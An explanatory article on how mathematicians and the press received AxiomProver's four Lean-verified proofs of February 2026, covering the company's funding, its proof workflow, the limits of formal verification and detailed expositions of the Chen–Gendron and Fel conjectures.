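# How mathematicians and the press received AxiomProver's four proofs of February 2026

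## The announcement and what a computer-checked proof shows

AxiomProver is an AI system built by Axiom Math, a startup in Palo Alto, California. It takes a problem in ordinary mathematical language and tries to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In the first days of February 2026, the company posted four papers on arXiv, a server where mathematicians share papers before a journal has accepted them. On 4 February, WIRED reported that AxiomProver had solved four previously unsolved problems.

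Lean's checker accepts all four of AxiomProver's proofs, which shows that they are correct but not that they are new or interesting. Leon Mirsky, it turned out, had already published one of the results in 1947.

### Axiom Math and its money

Carina Hong's company, Axiom, began in March 2025, according to Ngo (2025), in *Building math AI startup*. Hong studied at MIT, won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research in mathematics, held a Rhodes Scholarship, and left a Stanford doctorate in law and mathematics to run Axiom, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. Before she had a product, The Information reported that she was seeking $50 million at a valuation of $300 million to $500 million. At the start of October, SiliconANGLE reported in *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) that she had raised $64 million at a valuation of $300 million,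 in a round led by the venture firm B Capital.

In December 2025 Hong hired Ken Ono, a University of Virginia number theorist who had taught her, as founding mathematician and fifteenth employee. *The math legend who just left academia*, a newspaper profile clipped by UW–Madison, counts Hong among ten Morgan Prize winners he mentored. Ono is on leave from Virginia. He said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that his salary is close to his old one and that he has shares in Axiom. The magazine had first printed that he had no equity, and corrected the article on 1 May. The shares matter because Ono is an author of all four papers and has spoken for the company in the press.

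People who follow AI and mathematics already knew Axiom's name from December 2025, when AxiomProver attempted the problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it solved eight of the twelve problems before the exam ended and the other four in the following days.

Axiom announced its larger funding round on 12 March 2026, five weeks after the WIRED report. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) reported that Menlo Ventures led the $200 million round, which valued the company at $1.6 billion. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* later gave the same figures. Investors were betting more on software that checks AI-written code than on theorems. The two are closely related, because a program's specification can also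 be written as a statement in Lean, and showing that the program meets it then requires a proof.

### From the January meetings to the WIRED report

The sequence was short:

- January 2026: At the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual conference in the United States, Dawei Chen of Boston College told Ono about a conjecture on which some of his own theorems depended. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one*, date their project to that conference.
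- 3 February: This date stands on Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, and on Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), *Almost all primes are partially regular*.
- 4 February: WIRED published its report. The date comes from a blog post by an Ericsson executive, Dohler, in *AI Math Startup Cracks Four Long-Standing Unsolved Mathematical Problems*.
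- 5 February: Axiom told the story of Fel's conjecture on its own site, in Axiom Math's *Proof of Concept* (2026).
- 7 February: On the Lean community's forum, Nguyễn (2026), in *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, asked whether the new result was a big deal. Another member replied that four papers on arXiv now mentioned the system.

The fourth paper is Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), *Dead ends in square-free digit walks*. WIRED published its report one day after the date on two of the papers, so outside readers had almost no time to look for earlier work.

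### The four results

Two of the problems were conjectures in the strict sense, statements that a mathematician had published as probably true. Chen and Gendron (2021), in *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*, needed to know whether a certain count of pairs of whole numbers is odd or even. They verified their guess for k up to 21, and several of their theorems depend on it. Leonid Fel's conjecture, from a December 2020 preprint, is a formula about sets such as the amounts one can pay exactly with coins of given values.

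The question about dead ends came less directly from earlier work. In *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences*, Miller and colleagues (2020) studied whether one can keep appending digits to a number forever without making it divisible by a perfect square larger than 1, and used a probabilistic model to estimate the odds. Axiom's mathematicians then asked how often a number cannot be extended this way by even one digit, and compared the true frequency with the model's prediction. They formulated the statement about primes themselves, gave it to AxiomProver, and described it as new "to the best of our knowledge".

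| Result | Field | Who posed the question, and when | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Geometry of surfaces, reduced to number theory | Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron, preprint of January 2021 | *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* |
| Fel's conjecture | Commutative algebra and additive number theory | Leonid Fel, preprint of December 2020, in print in 2022 | *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* |
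| Frequency of dead ends | Number theory (square-free numbers) | Axiom's mathematicians, in response to Steven J. Miller and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal version 2024) | *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* |
| Partial regularity of almost all primes | Number theory (Bernoulli numbers) | Axiom's mathematicians, 2026, after nineteenth-century work by Ernst Kummer | *Almost all primes are partially regular* |

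"Four unsolved problems" is therefore a generous description. Most newspaper readers would not think that proving a theorem nobody had asked for counts as solving an unsolved problem, though such a theorem can still be worth having.

WIRED linked one of the four results to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. This must be the paper on partially regular primes, because the other three don't involve Fermat. Axiom Math's post about that paper, *Primes*, begins with Fermat and presents the new theorem as a refinement of Kummer's approach to Fermat's equation.

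### From a text file to a paper

Axiom ran AxiomProver on the four problems in much the same way, and Fel's conjecture is the clearest example. Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver three files. One contained the conjecture and its definitions in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for their papers. Another, task.md, contained a single instruction to state and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean. The third specified Lean version 4.26.0.

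AxiomProver then wrote two files, problem.lean, which is a formalization of the problem (a translation of its statement into Lean), and solution.lean, which contains the proof. To build the proof, the system broke the argument into smaller lemmas and used Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. Axiom Math states that once the system had started, nobody gave it hints, added lemmas by hand or repaired its proof. This is what the company's papers mean by "autonomous". Ono told Axios that in some cases the whole process took roughly 24 hours.

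For Fel's conjecture and the problem about primes, AxiomProver received the finished statement and had to prove it. For the dead-ends problem, it received only the question and had to find the formula as well as prove it. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, Axiom first gave the system the conjecture alone and got back a strategy, then asked it for a Lean proof of one lemma in that strategy.

People picked the problems, which matters for judging the results. Chen and colleagues chose Fel's conjecture partly because they expected the existing Mathlib library to be enough to support the proof, and they gave the same reason for choosing the problem about dead ends. Four successes on problems picked this way are weak evidence of how the system would do on problems picked at random.

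The next step is to compare the two output files, because a proof file can compile and still prove the wrong thing, for instance if it changes a definition. For the Chen–Gendron lemma, Chen and colleagues used AXLE, a free toolkit made by Axiom. The check confirmed that solution.lean compiles and proves the statement in problem.lean, that the main theorem contains no "sorry" (the keyword that lets a Lean author leave a gap to fill later), and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. An outsider need not trust Axiom's tool for this kind of comparison, because the code repository for Axiom Math's *Almost all primes are partially regular* has instructions for running a comparator from the Lean project itself.

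People do the last stage, because a Lean file is hard to read. In January, Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) described a competition problem whose solution takes a couple of paragraphs in English and 2,054 lines in Lean. The proof about primes is about 3,500 lines long. More than 1,000 of them establish a consequence of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical fact about the denominators of Bernoulli numbers, which the paper just cites. Chen and colleagues had to digest the code, work out the idea, and write an exposition of it, which they did without AI. They add that AxiomProver's proofs do not, at first glance, resemble the ones in the paper. The argument in the paper is therefore a human reconstruction. Lean checked the original, so the check would not catch a mistake in the exposition.

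### What the check settles, and what it leaves open

Lean builds every proof out of elementary inferences, and a small core program, the kernel, checks them one at a time. If the kernel accepts solution.lean, the formal statement follows from the axioms, whether a person or an AI wrote the file and however they found the idea. This check is very useful for AI-written proofs, because language models can easily write arguments that read well but contain a mistake.

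Computer checking can also reveal errors in proofs written by people. In October 2026, according to Axiom Math's *Selected publications*, the company's engineers were formalizing a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the classification of finite simple groups, when they found counterexamples to an assertion that the proof used. Other proofs of the theorem remain valid.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. As Chen and colleagues put it, a formal proof reduces the question of correctness to whether the formal statement captures the intended one. This matters here because AxiomProver wrote both problem.lean and solution.lean, and the comparator only checks one file against the other, so someone has to read problem.lean to confirm that it states the intended problem.

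The pitfalls are mundane. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction among them stops at zero, and "n − (n + 1) = 0 for every n" is a true theorem of Lean. The lemma behind the Chen–Gendron conjecture has the form

N_k(n) = F_k(n + 1) − F_k(n),

where N_k(n) is the count of pairs and F_k(n) is a sum of rounded-down fractions. In the Lean version the equation holds between integers, where subtraction has its usual meaning, and Chen and colleagues explain this choice so that readers can check it. As it happens the precaution was not needed, since F_k(n) never decreases as n grows. But someone has to look at the definition to know that. A contradictory set of hypotheses would be worse, because from a contradiction Lean will accept a proof of anything at all.

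How much of a paper the Lean file covers also matters. For Fel's conjecture it covers the whole formula, but in the Chen–Gendron case it covers only the one lemma. The rest of the proof of that conjecture relies on classical number theory that nobody formalized for this proof, and the theorems about surfaces rest on Chen and Gendron's earlier unformalized work. For the primes, the file covers the main theorem but not the consequences that Chen and colleagues draw from it using older results. The unformalized parts are not doubtful for that reason, since people have read them and believe them, which is how mathematics is usually accepted.

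A computer check doesn't show whether a result is new. Mathlib is a library of proofs, not a record of what mathematicians have published, and a proof of an old theorem compiles as readily as a proof of a new one. To find out if a theorem is new, someone has to search the literature or ask a person who knows it.

A computer check is even further from showing that a result is important. The people who answered Nguyễn on the Lean forum argued about whether Fel's conjecture was hard, whether anyone but Fel had ever worked on it, and whether Axiom had oversold the result, but none of them disputed the proof.

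## The Chen–Gendron conjecture: a proof delivered overnight

Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron study the geometry of flat surfaces, but their conjecture is about counting pairs of whole numbers. Explaining the connection requires some geometry.

### Flat surfaces with corners

Two equilateral paper triangles, laid one on top of the other and taped together along all three edges, form a topological sphere. The surface is flat everywhere, even across the taped edges, except at the three corners, where the angles add up to 120° each instead of 360°. A small arrow that slides once around a corner without rotating comes back pointing a third of a turn away from its original direction.

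A k-differential describes a surface of this kind on which every such rotation is a multiple of 1/k of a full turn. The taped triangles are an example with k = 3. Formally, a k-differential is defined on a Riemann surface, which is a surface on which calculus with complex numbers makes sense. Near each point it looks like f(z)dzᵏ, where the function f may vanish or blow up at isolated places. These zeros and poles are the corners. At a zero of order m, the total angle is (m + k)/k full turns. The same formula works for a pole if its order is counted as negative and m is greater than −k. The other poles lie infinitely far away. Each corner of the taped triangles has a total angle of a third of a full turn, so it is a pole with m = −2.

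A stratum is the space of all k-differentials with a given k, a given number of holes in the surface (its genus) and given orders of the zeros and poles. Chen and Yu (2026), in *An algebro-geometric perspective on the topology of moduli spaces of differentials*, describe finding a stratum's connected components as the most fundamental step in understanding its topology. Two surfaces lie in the same component if one can be deformed into the other while keeping the orders fixed. Showing that a stratum has more than one component requires a quantity that such a deformation cannot change.

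Spin parity is a quantity of this kind. Suppose first that k = 1 and all the orders are even. Along a closed loop on the surface, the loop's direction makes some number of full turns. Pushing the loop across a zero of order m changes that number by m, which is even, so whether the number is odd or even depends only on how the loop winds around the holes. Each hole has one loop around it and one through it. Adding 1 to each loop's number of turns and multiplying the two results gives a product for that hole. The spin parity of the surface is whether the sum of these products over all the holes is odd or even. Maxim Kontsevich and Anton Zorich showed in 2003 that a stratum with k = 1 and no poles has at most three components. Spin parity and a kind of symmetry called hyperelliptic are enough to tell them apart.

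For larger k an arrow can come back rotated, so the number of turns no longer has a clear meaning on the original surface. Chen and Gendron therefore compute the parity on a larger surface, the canonical cover, which consists of k copies of the original joined so that the rotations disappear. Three copies of the taped triangles contain six triangles, which fit together into a regular hexagon with opposite sides glued. This is a torus with no corners. Straight loops on it make no turns, so the sum is (0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 1 and the spin parity is odd.

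That was easy because the cover has only one hole. When k is a larger odd number, a sphere with three corners usually has a cover with (k − 1)/2 holes, and drawing pictures stops being practical.

### From surfaces to a count

The appendix of *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials* contains a way around this for odd k; an explicit formula already existed for even k. Spin parity is also the parity of the dimension of a certain space of functions on the cover. Chen and Gendron used the cover's k-fold symmetry to choose a basis for this space. In the main case, where the orders at the three corners share no factor with k, each basis function corresponds to three non-negative whole numbers that add up to (k − 3)/2 and satisfy a congruence, so the dimension is the number of such triples.

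After a change of variables this becomes a count of pairs. Let k be odd, and let n be a whole number such that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. Then N_k(n) is the number of pairs of positive whole numbers (b₁, b₂) such that

- b₁ and b₂ are both at most (k − 1)/2,
- b₁ + b₂ is at least (k + 1)/2, and
- b₂ and n·b₁ leave the same remainder on division by k.

Conjecture A.10 states that N_k(n) is odd exactly when ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ is odd, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number.

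For k = 5 and n = 1, both numbers must be 1 or 2, add up to at least 3, and be equal. Only (2, 2) qualifies, so N₅(1) = 1, and ⌊6/4⌋ is also 1. For k = 7 and n = 2, the numbers go up to 3 and must add up to at least 4. If b₁ = 1, then b₂ = 2 and the sum is too small. If b₁ is 2 or 3, the remainder is 4 or 6, which is too large. So N₇(2) = 0, while ⌊8/4⌋ = 2. These values satisfy the conjecture because both are even, and only their parity has to match. The taped triangles correspond to k = 3 and n = 1, where the only pair is (1, 1), which agrees with the odd parity of the torus.

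In the table that Chen and Gendron computed, N₁₉(n) varies irregularly with n between 1, 3 and 5, but is never even. They proved the case n = 1, where N_k(1) is the number of whole numbers from (k + 1)/4 to (k − 1)/2. For other values of n they had only numerical evidence.

Because of this gap, three theorems in the appendix were marked as conditional. They give the spin parity for spheres when k is an odd prime, for spheres when k is any odd number greater than 1, and for tori. The argument is by induction. If two corners of a sphere merge, the parity of the original surface is the sum of the parities of a sphere with three corners and a sphere with one corner fewer than the original. Repeating this reduces everything to spheres with three corners, the case that needs the count. The paper's main theorems, including a classification of the components for k = 2 with arbitrary poles, did not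 use the conjecture. In the abstract, Chen and Gendron called it "an amusing conjecture in number theory".

### The proof

AxiomProver's idea begins with the number on the right-hand side, ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋, which is even when k leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 on division by 8 and odd when the remainder is 3 or 5. Number theorists know this pattern from the problem of deciding when 2 is a square modulo a prime.

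For an odd prime p and a whole number a that p does not divide, the Legendre symbol (a/p) is +1 if some square leaves the same remainder as a on division by p, and −1 otherwise. For example, (2/7) = +1, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2. But (2/5) = −1, because squares leave only the remainders 0, 1 and 4. The Jacobi symbol extends this to any odd k that shares no factor with a. To compute (a/k), split k into primes, with repetition, and multiply the Legendre symbols. Thus (2/15) = (2/3)(2/5) = (−1)(−1) = +1. A classical law states that (2/k) is +1 when k leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, and −1 when it leaves 3 or 5. So the conjecture is equivalent to

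(−1)^N_k(n) = (2/k).

This helps because two old lemmas compute Jacobi symbols by counting. Let m = (k − 1)/2. The Gauss–Schering lemma gives (a/k) = (−1)ʰ, where h is how many of the numbers a, 2a, …, ma leave a remainder greater than m when divided by k. Eisenstein's lemma gives (a/k) = (−1)ˢ for odd a, where s = ⌊a/k⌋ + ⌊2a/k⌋ + … + ⌊ma/k⌋.

The proof combines the two numbers in a single sum,

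F_k(a) = ⌊(a + m)/k⌋ + ⌊(2a + m)/k⌋ + … + ⌊(ma + m)/k⌋.

Adding m before dividing raises a term by 1 exactly when the remainder is greater than m, so F_k(a) = s + h. If a is odd, s and h have the same parity because they give the same symbol, so F_k(a) is even. If a is even, Eisenstein's lemma applies instead to a + k, which is odd and has the same Jacobi symbol. Replacing a with a + k adds 1 + 2 + … + m to s, so F_k(a) has the same parity as 1 + 2 + … + m = (k² − 1)/8. Checking the four possible remainders of k when divided by 8 shows that this is the parity of ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. This is Lemma 2.4 in the paper by Chen and colleagues.

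Lemma 2.5 connects the sum to the pairs:

N_k(n) = F_k(n + 1) − F_k(n).

One of n and n + 1 is odd, and its sum is even. The other is even, and its sum has the parity of ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. So the difference has that parity too, which proves the conjecture.

Lemma 2.5 follows from comparing the two sums term by term. For a given b₁, going from n to n + 1 adds b₁ to the number being divided by k, and the rounded quotient either stays the same or goes up by 1. It goes up exactly when the remainder of n·b₁ is at most m and the remainder plus b₁ is at least m + 1, which are the conditions for b₁ and the remainder to form one of the pairs in N_k(n). The table makes this comparison for the two examples above.

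| k and n | b₁ | Remainder of n·b₁ | Does the pair count? | Term in F_k(n + 1) | Term in F_k(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | No, the sum is only 2 | ⌊4/5⌋ = 0 | ⌊3/5⌋ = 0 |
| k = 5, n = 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes | ⌊6/5⌋ = 1 | ⌊4/5⌋ = 0 |
| k = 7, n = 2 | 1 | 2 | No, the sum is only 3 | ⌊6/7⌋ = 0 | ⌊5/7⌋ = 0 |
| k = 7, n = 2 | 2 | 4 | No, 4 is more than 3 | ⌊9/7⌋ = 1 | ⌊7/7⌋ = 1 |
| k = 7, n = 2 | 3 | 6 | No, 6 is more than 3 | ⌊12/7⌋ = 1 | ⌊9/7⌋ = 1 |

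For k = 5 this gives F₅(2) − F₅(1) = 1 − 0 = 1, which is N₅(1). For k = 7 it gives 2 − 2 = 0, which is N₇(2).

The argument takes a few pages and uses no mathematics newer than the nineteenth century. In hindsight, Chen and Gendron came close to it in 2021. To state their conditional theorems, they separated the prime factors of k that leave a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8 from those that leave 3 or 5. The number 2 is a square modulo each prime in the first group and modulo none in the second, but Chen and Gendron did not use the symbol that records this difference.

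### How the problem reached Axiom

According to WIRED, Chen had tried and failed to get a proof from ChatGPT. He told Ono about the conjecture at the January conference, and the next morning Ono had a proof from AxiomProver. Chen's failed attempts are weak evidence about how the two systems compare, since results depend heavily on the model and the prompts.

Ono told WIRED that AxiomProver had found something that all the humans had missed. Chen said that everything fell into place naturally once he had the proof. Their paper similarly describes the reduction as the "key elusive step that had not been noticed earlier".

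It is hard to know how many people had looked at the conjecture. It appeared more than fifty pages into a geometry paper, where few number theorists would come across it. Chen did discuss it with at least one, Dubi Kelmer of Boston College, whom he thanked in 2021 for "interesting conversations" about it. So some informed thought over five years had not solved the problem, but specialists had probably not made a sustained effort. A short proof from textbook lemmas is consistent with this. AxiomProver's contribution was still not trivial, because Chen and colleagues report that nobody gave it a hint about Jacobi symbols, so it had to find the connection itself.

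Dawei Chen, whose problem AxiomProver solved, is also the first author of the paper about the solution. The other four authors, Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Ono and Jujian Zhang, all give Axiom's address. Dawei Chen knows better than almost anyone how much the conjecture mattered to the geometry, but he is not an outside judge. Gendron would be a better judge, since he posed the conjecture and had no part in the new paper, but he does not seem to have commented publicly.

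### How much of the proof Lean checked

WIRED wrote that AxiomProver had devised a proof and then verified it itself. That is true only of Lemma 2.5, the one lemma the Lean file covers. The file does not include Lemma 2.4, with its Jacobi-symbol argument, or the geometry.

Chen and colleagues explain the decision by saying that Lemma 2.4 depends on the lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering, which are well established but would take extra work to formalize in Lean. They wanted to test whether the system could discover new proofs rather than use the experiment for "library building".

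This explanation is reasonable for the two classical lemmas. But Lemma 2.4 is a short new argument that applies those lemmas to F_k(a), and Axiom could have formalized it with the two lemmas as assumptions. The insight that Ono praised is in the part that Lean did not check. People checked it instead, which is not hard because the argument is about a page of elementary arithmetic, but a reader of WIRED would have thought that the computer had checked it.

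The instructions to AxiomProver included the condition that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. In its Lean solution, the system put an underscore before the name of this condition, which is how Lean users mark a hypothesis that a proof does not need. So the identity holds more generally than Axiom's mathematicians had asked the system to prove. The conjecture still needs the condition. For k = 9 and n = 3, which share the factor 3, the only pair is (4, 3), and the identity correctly gives F₉(4) − F₉(3) = 4 − 3 = 1. But ⌊10/4⌋ = 2, so the parities disagree.

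### The February and July versions

The first version of the paper, dated 4 February 2026, the day of the WIRED report, already disclosed the limit on the formalization. The abstract states that AxiomProver obtained the proof and formalized "the proof of the combinatorial identity", and the appendix names the lemma that Lean checked and the one it did not. The paper is therefore not to blame for WIRED's wording, although a reader who doesn't know that the identity is only one step could easily misread the sentence in the abstract.

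In the 7 July version, Chen and colleagues kept the passage about the scope of the formalization almost word for word. They made its practical meaning clearer by printing the Lean statement of Lemma 2.5, so that readers can compare it with the version in ordinary notation, and by adding the AXLE check.

They also added a paragraph saying that the system ran autonomously, which is true of the Lean stage. But after the system had found the strategy, people decided which lemma to send back to it, so the project was not autonomous from beginning to end.

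Unlike the February version, the July version thanks a referee. In May, Axios had reported that five journals had accepted papers built on the company's proofs, but it did not go through them individually.

### What the proof adds to the geometry

The three conditional theorems now hold unconditionally, and a formula gives the spin parity of every k-differential on a sphere or torus for which the parity is defined. For a sphere with corners of orders 2m₁, 2m₂, and so on, and k odd, let dᵢ be the greatest common divisor of k and mᵢ. The parity is odd if (2/dᵢ) differs from (2/k) at an odd number of corners, and even otherwise. For the taped triangles, k = 3 and every dᵢ is 1. Since (2/1) = +1 and (2/3) = −1, the values differ at all three corners and the parity is odd, as the hexagon showed. The formula for tori is similar, with one extra term.

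The theorems do not reveal any new components, however. A stratum of k-differentials on a sphere is always connected, and mathematicians already had the classification for tori. They lacked the parity of each known component. The parities are useful because proofs about surfaces with more holes often work by degenerating them into simpler ones and adding up the parities. But this is a modest gain compared with the classification, which for k of 3 or more was still the large open problem in the area. Chen and Yu wrote in their January survey that very little was known about it, and they listed it among their open problems.

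Apisa and Aygun (2026) solved that problem in April, in *Components of strata of k-differentials and their orbit closures*, with a complete classification for every k and every genus. Apart from hyperelliptic components and k-differentials that are powers of simpler ones, both of which are well understood, a stratum has one component when the genus is at least 2 and k is greater than 3, unless k is odd and all the orders are even. In that case it has two, an odd one and an even one. There are exceptions for k = 3, including three strata in genus 3 with previously unknown components. The AxiomProver paper's statement that the classification for k ≥ 3 "remains largely unknown" was therefore out of date when it appeared again in July.

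Apisa and Aygun do not cite the AxiomProver paper. They define the parity for odd k from loops on the surface itself, counting in units of 1/k of a turn, instead of passing to the cover. With that definition a sphere, which has no holes, always has even parity, and there is nothing to count. They rely on Chen and Gendron's 2021 paper for the hyperelliptic components, but that part never depended on the conjecture. The lack of a citation suggests that the conjecture was an unresolved question in one approach to the subject and that the classification did not depend on it, but it is not a criticism of the AxiomProver proof.

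## Fel's conjecture: a proof produced from start to finish

Lean checked a single lemma in the Chen–Gendron case, but for Fel's conjecture AxiomProver wrote the whole proof in Lean, starting from a description of the problem in ordinary mathematical language. Fel's conjecture is an algebra problem that is easiest to explain with coins.

### Coins worth 3 and 5

With an unlimited supply of coins worth 3 and 5, one can pay 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and every larger amount. These amounts form a numerical semigroup, which is a set of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0 and the sum of any two of its members, and leaves out only finitely many numbers. The coin values are its generators. The numbers it leaves out, here 1, 2, 4 and 7, are its gaps. Mathematicians write this semigroup as ⟨3, 5⟩.

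Algebraists study a semigroup through the polynomials in z whose exponents all belong to it. For ⟨3, 5⟩, one can build all of these from x = z³ and y = z⁵. But x and y are not independent, because x⁵ and y³ both equal z¹⁵. In terms of coins, five 3s are worth the same as three 5s. A relation like this is called a syzygy, and its degree is the amount both sides add up to, in this case 15.

More generators give more syzygies. In ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, the equality 5 + 5 = 4 + 6 gives a relation of degree 10, and 4 + 4 + 4 = 6 + 6 gives one of degree 12. There is also a relation between these two relations, of degree 22. With many generators, there can be several further layers of relations between relations.

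Most of this information is contained in the Hilbert series, the sum of zˢ over all s in the semigroup. For ⟨3, 5⟩,

1 + z³ + z⁵ + z⁶ + z⁸ + … = (1 − z¹⁵) / ((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)).

The denominator counts every combination of coins, and the z¹⁵ in the numerator corrects for amounts payable in more than one way. For ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ the numerator is 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²², so the syzygy degrees appear as exponents, each with a sign determined by its layer.

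### What Fel conjectured

Leonid Fel works in the civil engineering department of the Technion in Haifa. He wanted to know how the syzygy degrees are related to the gaps. Let C_n be the sum of the nth powers of the degrees in the first layer, minus the same sum for the second layer, plus the sum for the third, and so on. C_n is 15ⁿ for ⟨3, 5⟩ and 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ for ⟨4, 5, 6⟩.

If the semigroup has m generators, the values of C_n for n below m depend only on m and the product of the generators. The gaps come in from n = m onwards. Fel therefore rescaled the later values, writing π for the product of the generators:

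K_p = (−1)ᵐ · p! · C_{m+p} / ((m + p)! · π), for p = 0, 1, 2, …

For ⟨3, 5⟩ this gives K_0 = 15² / (2 · 15) = 7.5.

Fel (2020), in *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies*, conjectured a formula for every K_p in December of that year:

K_p = Σ (p choose r) · T_{p−r}(σ) · G_r + (2ᵖ⁺¹ / (p + 1)) · T_{p+1}(δ),

where the sum runs over r from 0 to p. The ingredients are

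- G_r, the sum of the rth powers of the gaps, so that G_0 is the number of gaps,
- σ_k, the sum of the kth powers of the generators,
- δ_k = (σ_k − 1)/2ᵏ, and
- T_n, a polynomial that is the same for every semigroup. The first few are T_0 = 1, T_1(σ) = σ_1/2 and T_2(σ) = (3σ_1² + σ_2)/12.

When p = 0 the formula reduces to K_0 = G_0 + δ_1. The semigroup ⟨3, 5⟩ has four gaps, and δ_1 = (3 + 5 − 1)/2 = 3.5, so K_0 = 4 + 3.5 = 7.5, as before. When p = 1 the formula gives 14 + 16 + 7.5 = 37.5, where 14 is the sum of the gaps. The direct calculation, 15³ / (6 · 15), also gives 37.5.

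The formula is useful because its right-hand side involves only the gaps and the generators, not the syzygies. Fel also pointed out that if the formula held, every K_p would be positive.

Fel found the formula by looking for a pattern. He calculated K_0 to K_6, using Mathematica for the last three, and wrote that going further met with "enormous technical difficulties". But he recognised the polynomials in his results, which he had studied two months earlier in *Symmetric polynomials associated with numerical semigroups* (Fel 2020) after finding them in a special class of semigroups. To test the new formula, he assumed it for semigroups with two generators and recovered published expressions for the power sums of the gaps.

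### The proof

Fel's calculations became unmanageable largely because of how he extracted powers from the Hilbert series. He differentiated the numerator repeatedly and set z = 1. Differentiating zᶜ three times this way gives c(c − 1)(c − 2), but Fel needed c³. He then had to convert these products into powers, and the conversion gets longer with every derivative.

AxiomProver's proof replaces z with eᵗ instead. Then zᶜ becomes

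eᶜᵗ = 1 + ct + c²t²/2! + c³t³/3! + …,

and the powers of c appear by themselves. A series arranged like this, with the nth quantity multiplied by tⁿ/n!, is an exponential generating function.

The argument begins with an identity that Fel also used. Every non-negative whole number is either in the semigroup or a gap, so the Hilbert series and the sum of zᵍ over the gaps g add up to 1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z). Call the sum over the gaps Φ(z), the numerator of the Hilbert series Q(z), and its denominator P(z). Multiplying the identity by P(z) and rearranging gives

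Q(z) = P(z)/(1 − z) − P(z)Φ(z).

Once z = eᵗ, each piece of this equation generates one ingredient of the conjecture:

| Piece | What it generates |
|---|---|
| 1 − Q(eᵗ) | the syzygy sums C_n |
| Φ(eᵗ) | the gap sums G_r |
| P(eᵗ), after removing a factor ±π·tᵐ | the values T_n(σ) |
| P(eᵗ)/(1 − eᵗ), after removing a factor ±π·tᵐ⁻¹ | the values 2ⁿ·T_n(δ) |

The last row shows where the −1 in the definition of δ_k comes from. Dividing by 1 − eᵗ amounts to removing a generator equal to 1, which lowers every power sum by 1.

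Comparing the coefficients of tᵐ⁺ᵖ on the two sides gives Fel's formula. For ⟨3, 5⟩ and p = 0, the left-hand side is e¹⁵ᵗ, where the coefficient of t² is 225/2 = 112.5. The coefficient on the right-hand side is 15 · (3.5 + 4), which is also 112.5. Dividing both by 15 gives back 7.5 = 3.5 + 4.

Written out for people, the proof takes a few pages. Replacing z with eᵗ is a standard step when working with generating functions, and in retrospect it is natural here because the conjecture is about sums of powers. Axiom Math emphasised the intermediate identities, series expansions and bookkeeping around that step. That is a fair description of what a Lean proof requires, because an author can't skip routine calculations in Lean.

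### The connection to Ramanujan

Fel's conjecture has a looser connection to the formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who died in 1920, than WIRED reported. The magazine said that the conjecture involves formulas he wrote in a notebook.

In what mathematicians now call the Lost Notebook, Ramanujan defined a sequence of series U_0, U_2, U_4 and so on. For example,

U_4 = (1 − 3⁵q + 5⁵q³ − 7⁵q⁶ + …) / (1 − 3q + 5q³ − 7q⁶ + …).

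He expressed the first few in terms of Eisenstein series, E_2, E_4 and E_6, which are basic functions in number theory whose coefficients come from sums of powers of divisors. He found that U_4 = (5E_2² − 2E_4)/3. Compare this with one of Fel's polynomials:

T_4(σ) = (15σ_1⁴ + 30σ_1²σ_2 + 5σ_2² − 2σ_4)/240.

The last two terms follow Ramanujan's formula, with σ_2 and σ_4 in place of E_2 and E_4. Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono proved in *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials* (2025) that, for every n, one can obtain T_n from Ramanujan's series by such a substitution, provided one adds another series to correspond to σ_1. This works because the function (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2x generates the coefficients on both sides.

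Fel's polynomials share a pattern of coefficients with series in the notebook, though the polynomials themselves are not in it. Nobody had noticed the link when Fel stated the conjecture in 2020. The paper on AxiomProver's proof describes it and says that the proof does not use it.

The Lean file supports that statement. In the forum discussion that Nguyễn started, Bryan Wang and Adam Topaz narrowed the parts of Mathlib that the proof needs to four files. One is about Bernoulli numbers, which appear when one writes P(eᵗ) in terms of power sums, and none is about modular forms, the branch of number theory to which Ramanujan's series belong.

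Fel's conjecture links syzygies to gaps. Its connection to Ramanujan is a theorem that people proved in 2025 about the polynomials in the conjecture. A reader of WIRED could easily have thought that the AI had settled something Ramanujan left unfinished. A day later, the subtitle of Axiom Math's post encouraged the same misreading by calling the problem "an open conjecture linking syzygies to Ramanujan's identities".

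Those people included Fel himself and Ken Ono, who was still at Virginia and would join Axiom five months later. Their paper settled two other conjectures of Fel's about the polynomials T_n and restated this one as open. Axiom's mathematicians gave the renewed relevance of these polynomials as one reason for choosing the problem, citing the paper by Amdeberhan and colleagues. The relevance was real, but Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, had helped to create it.

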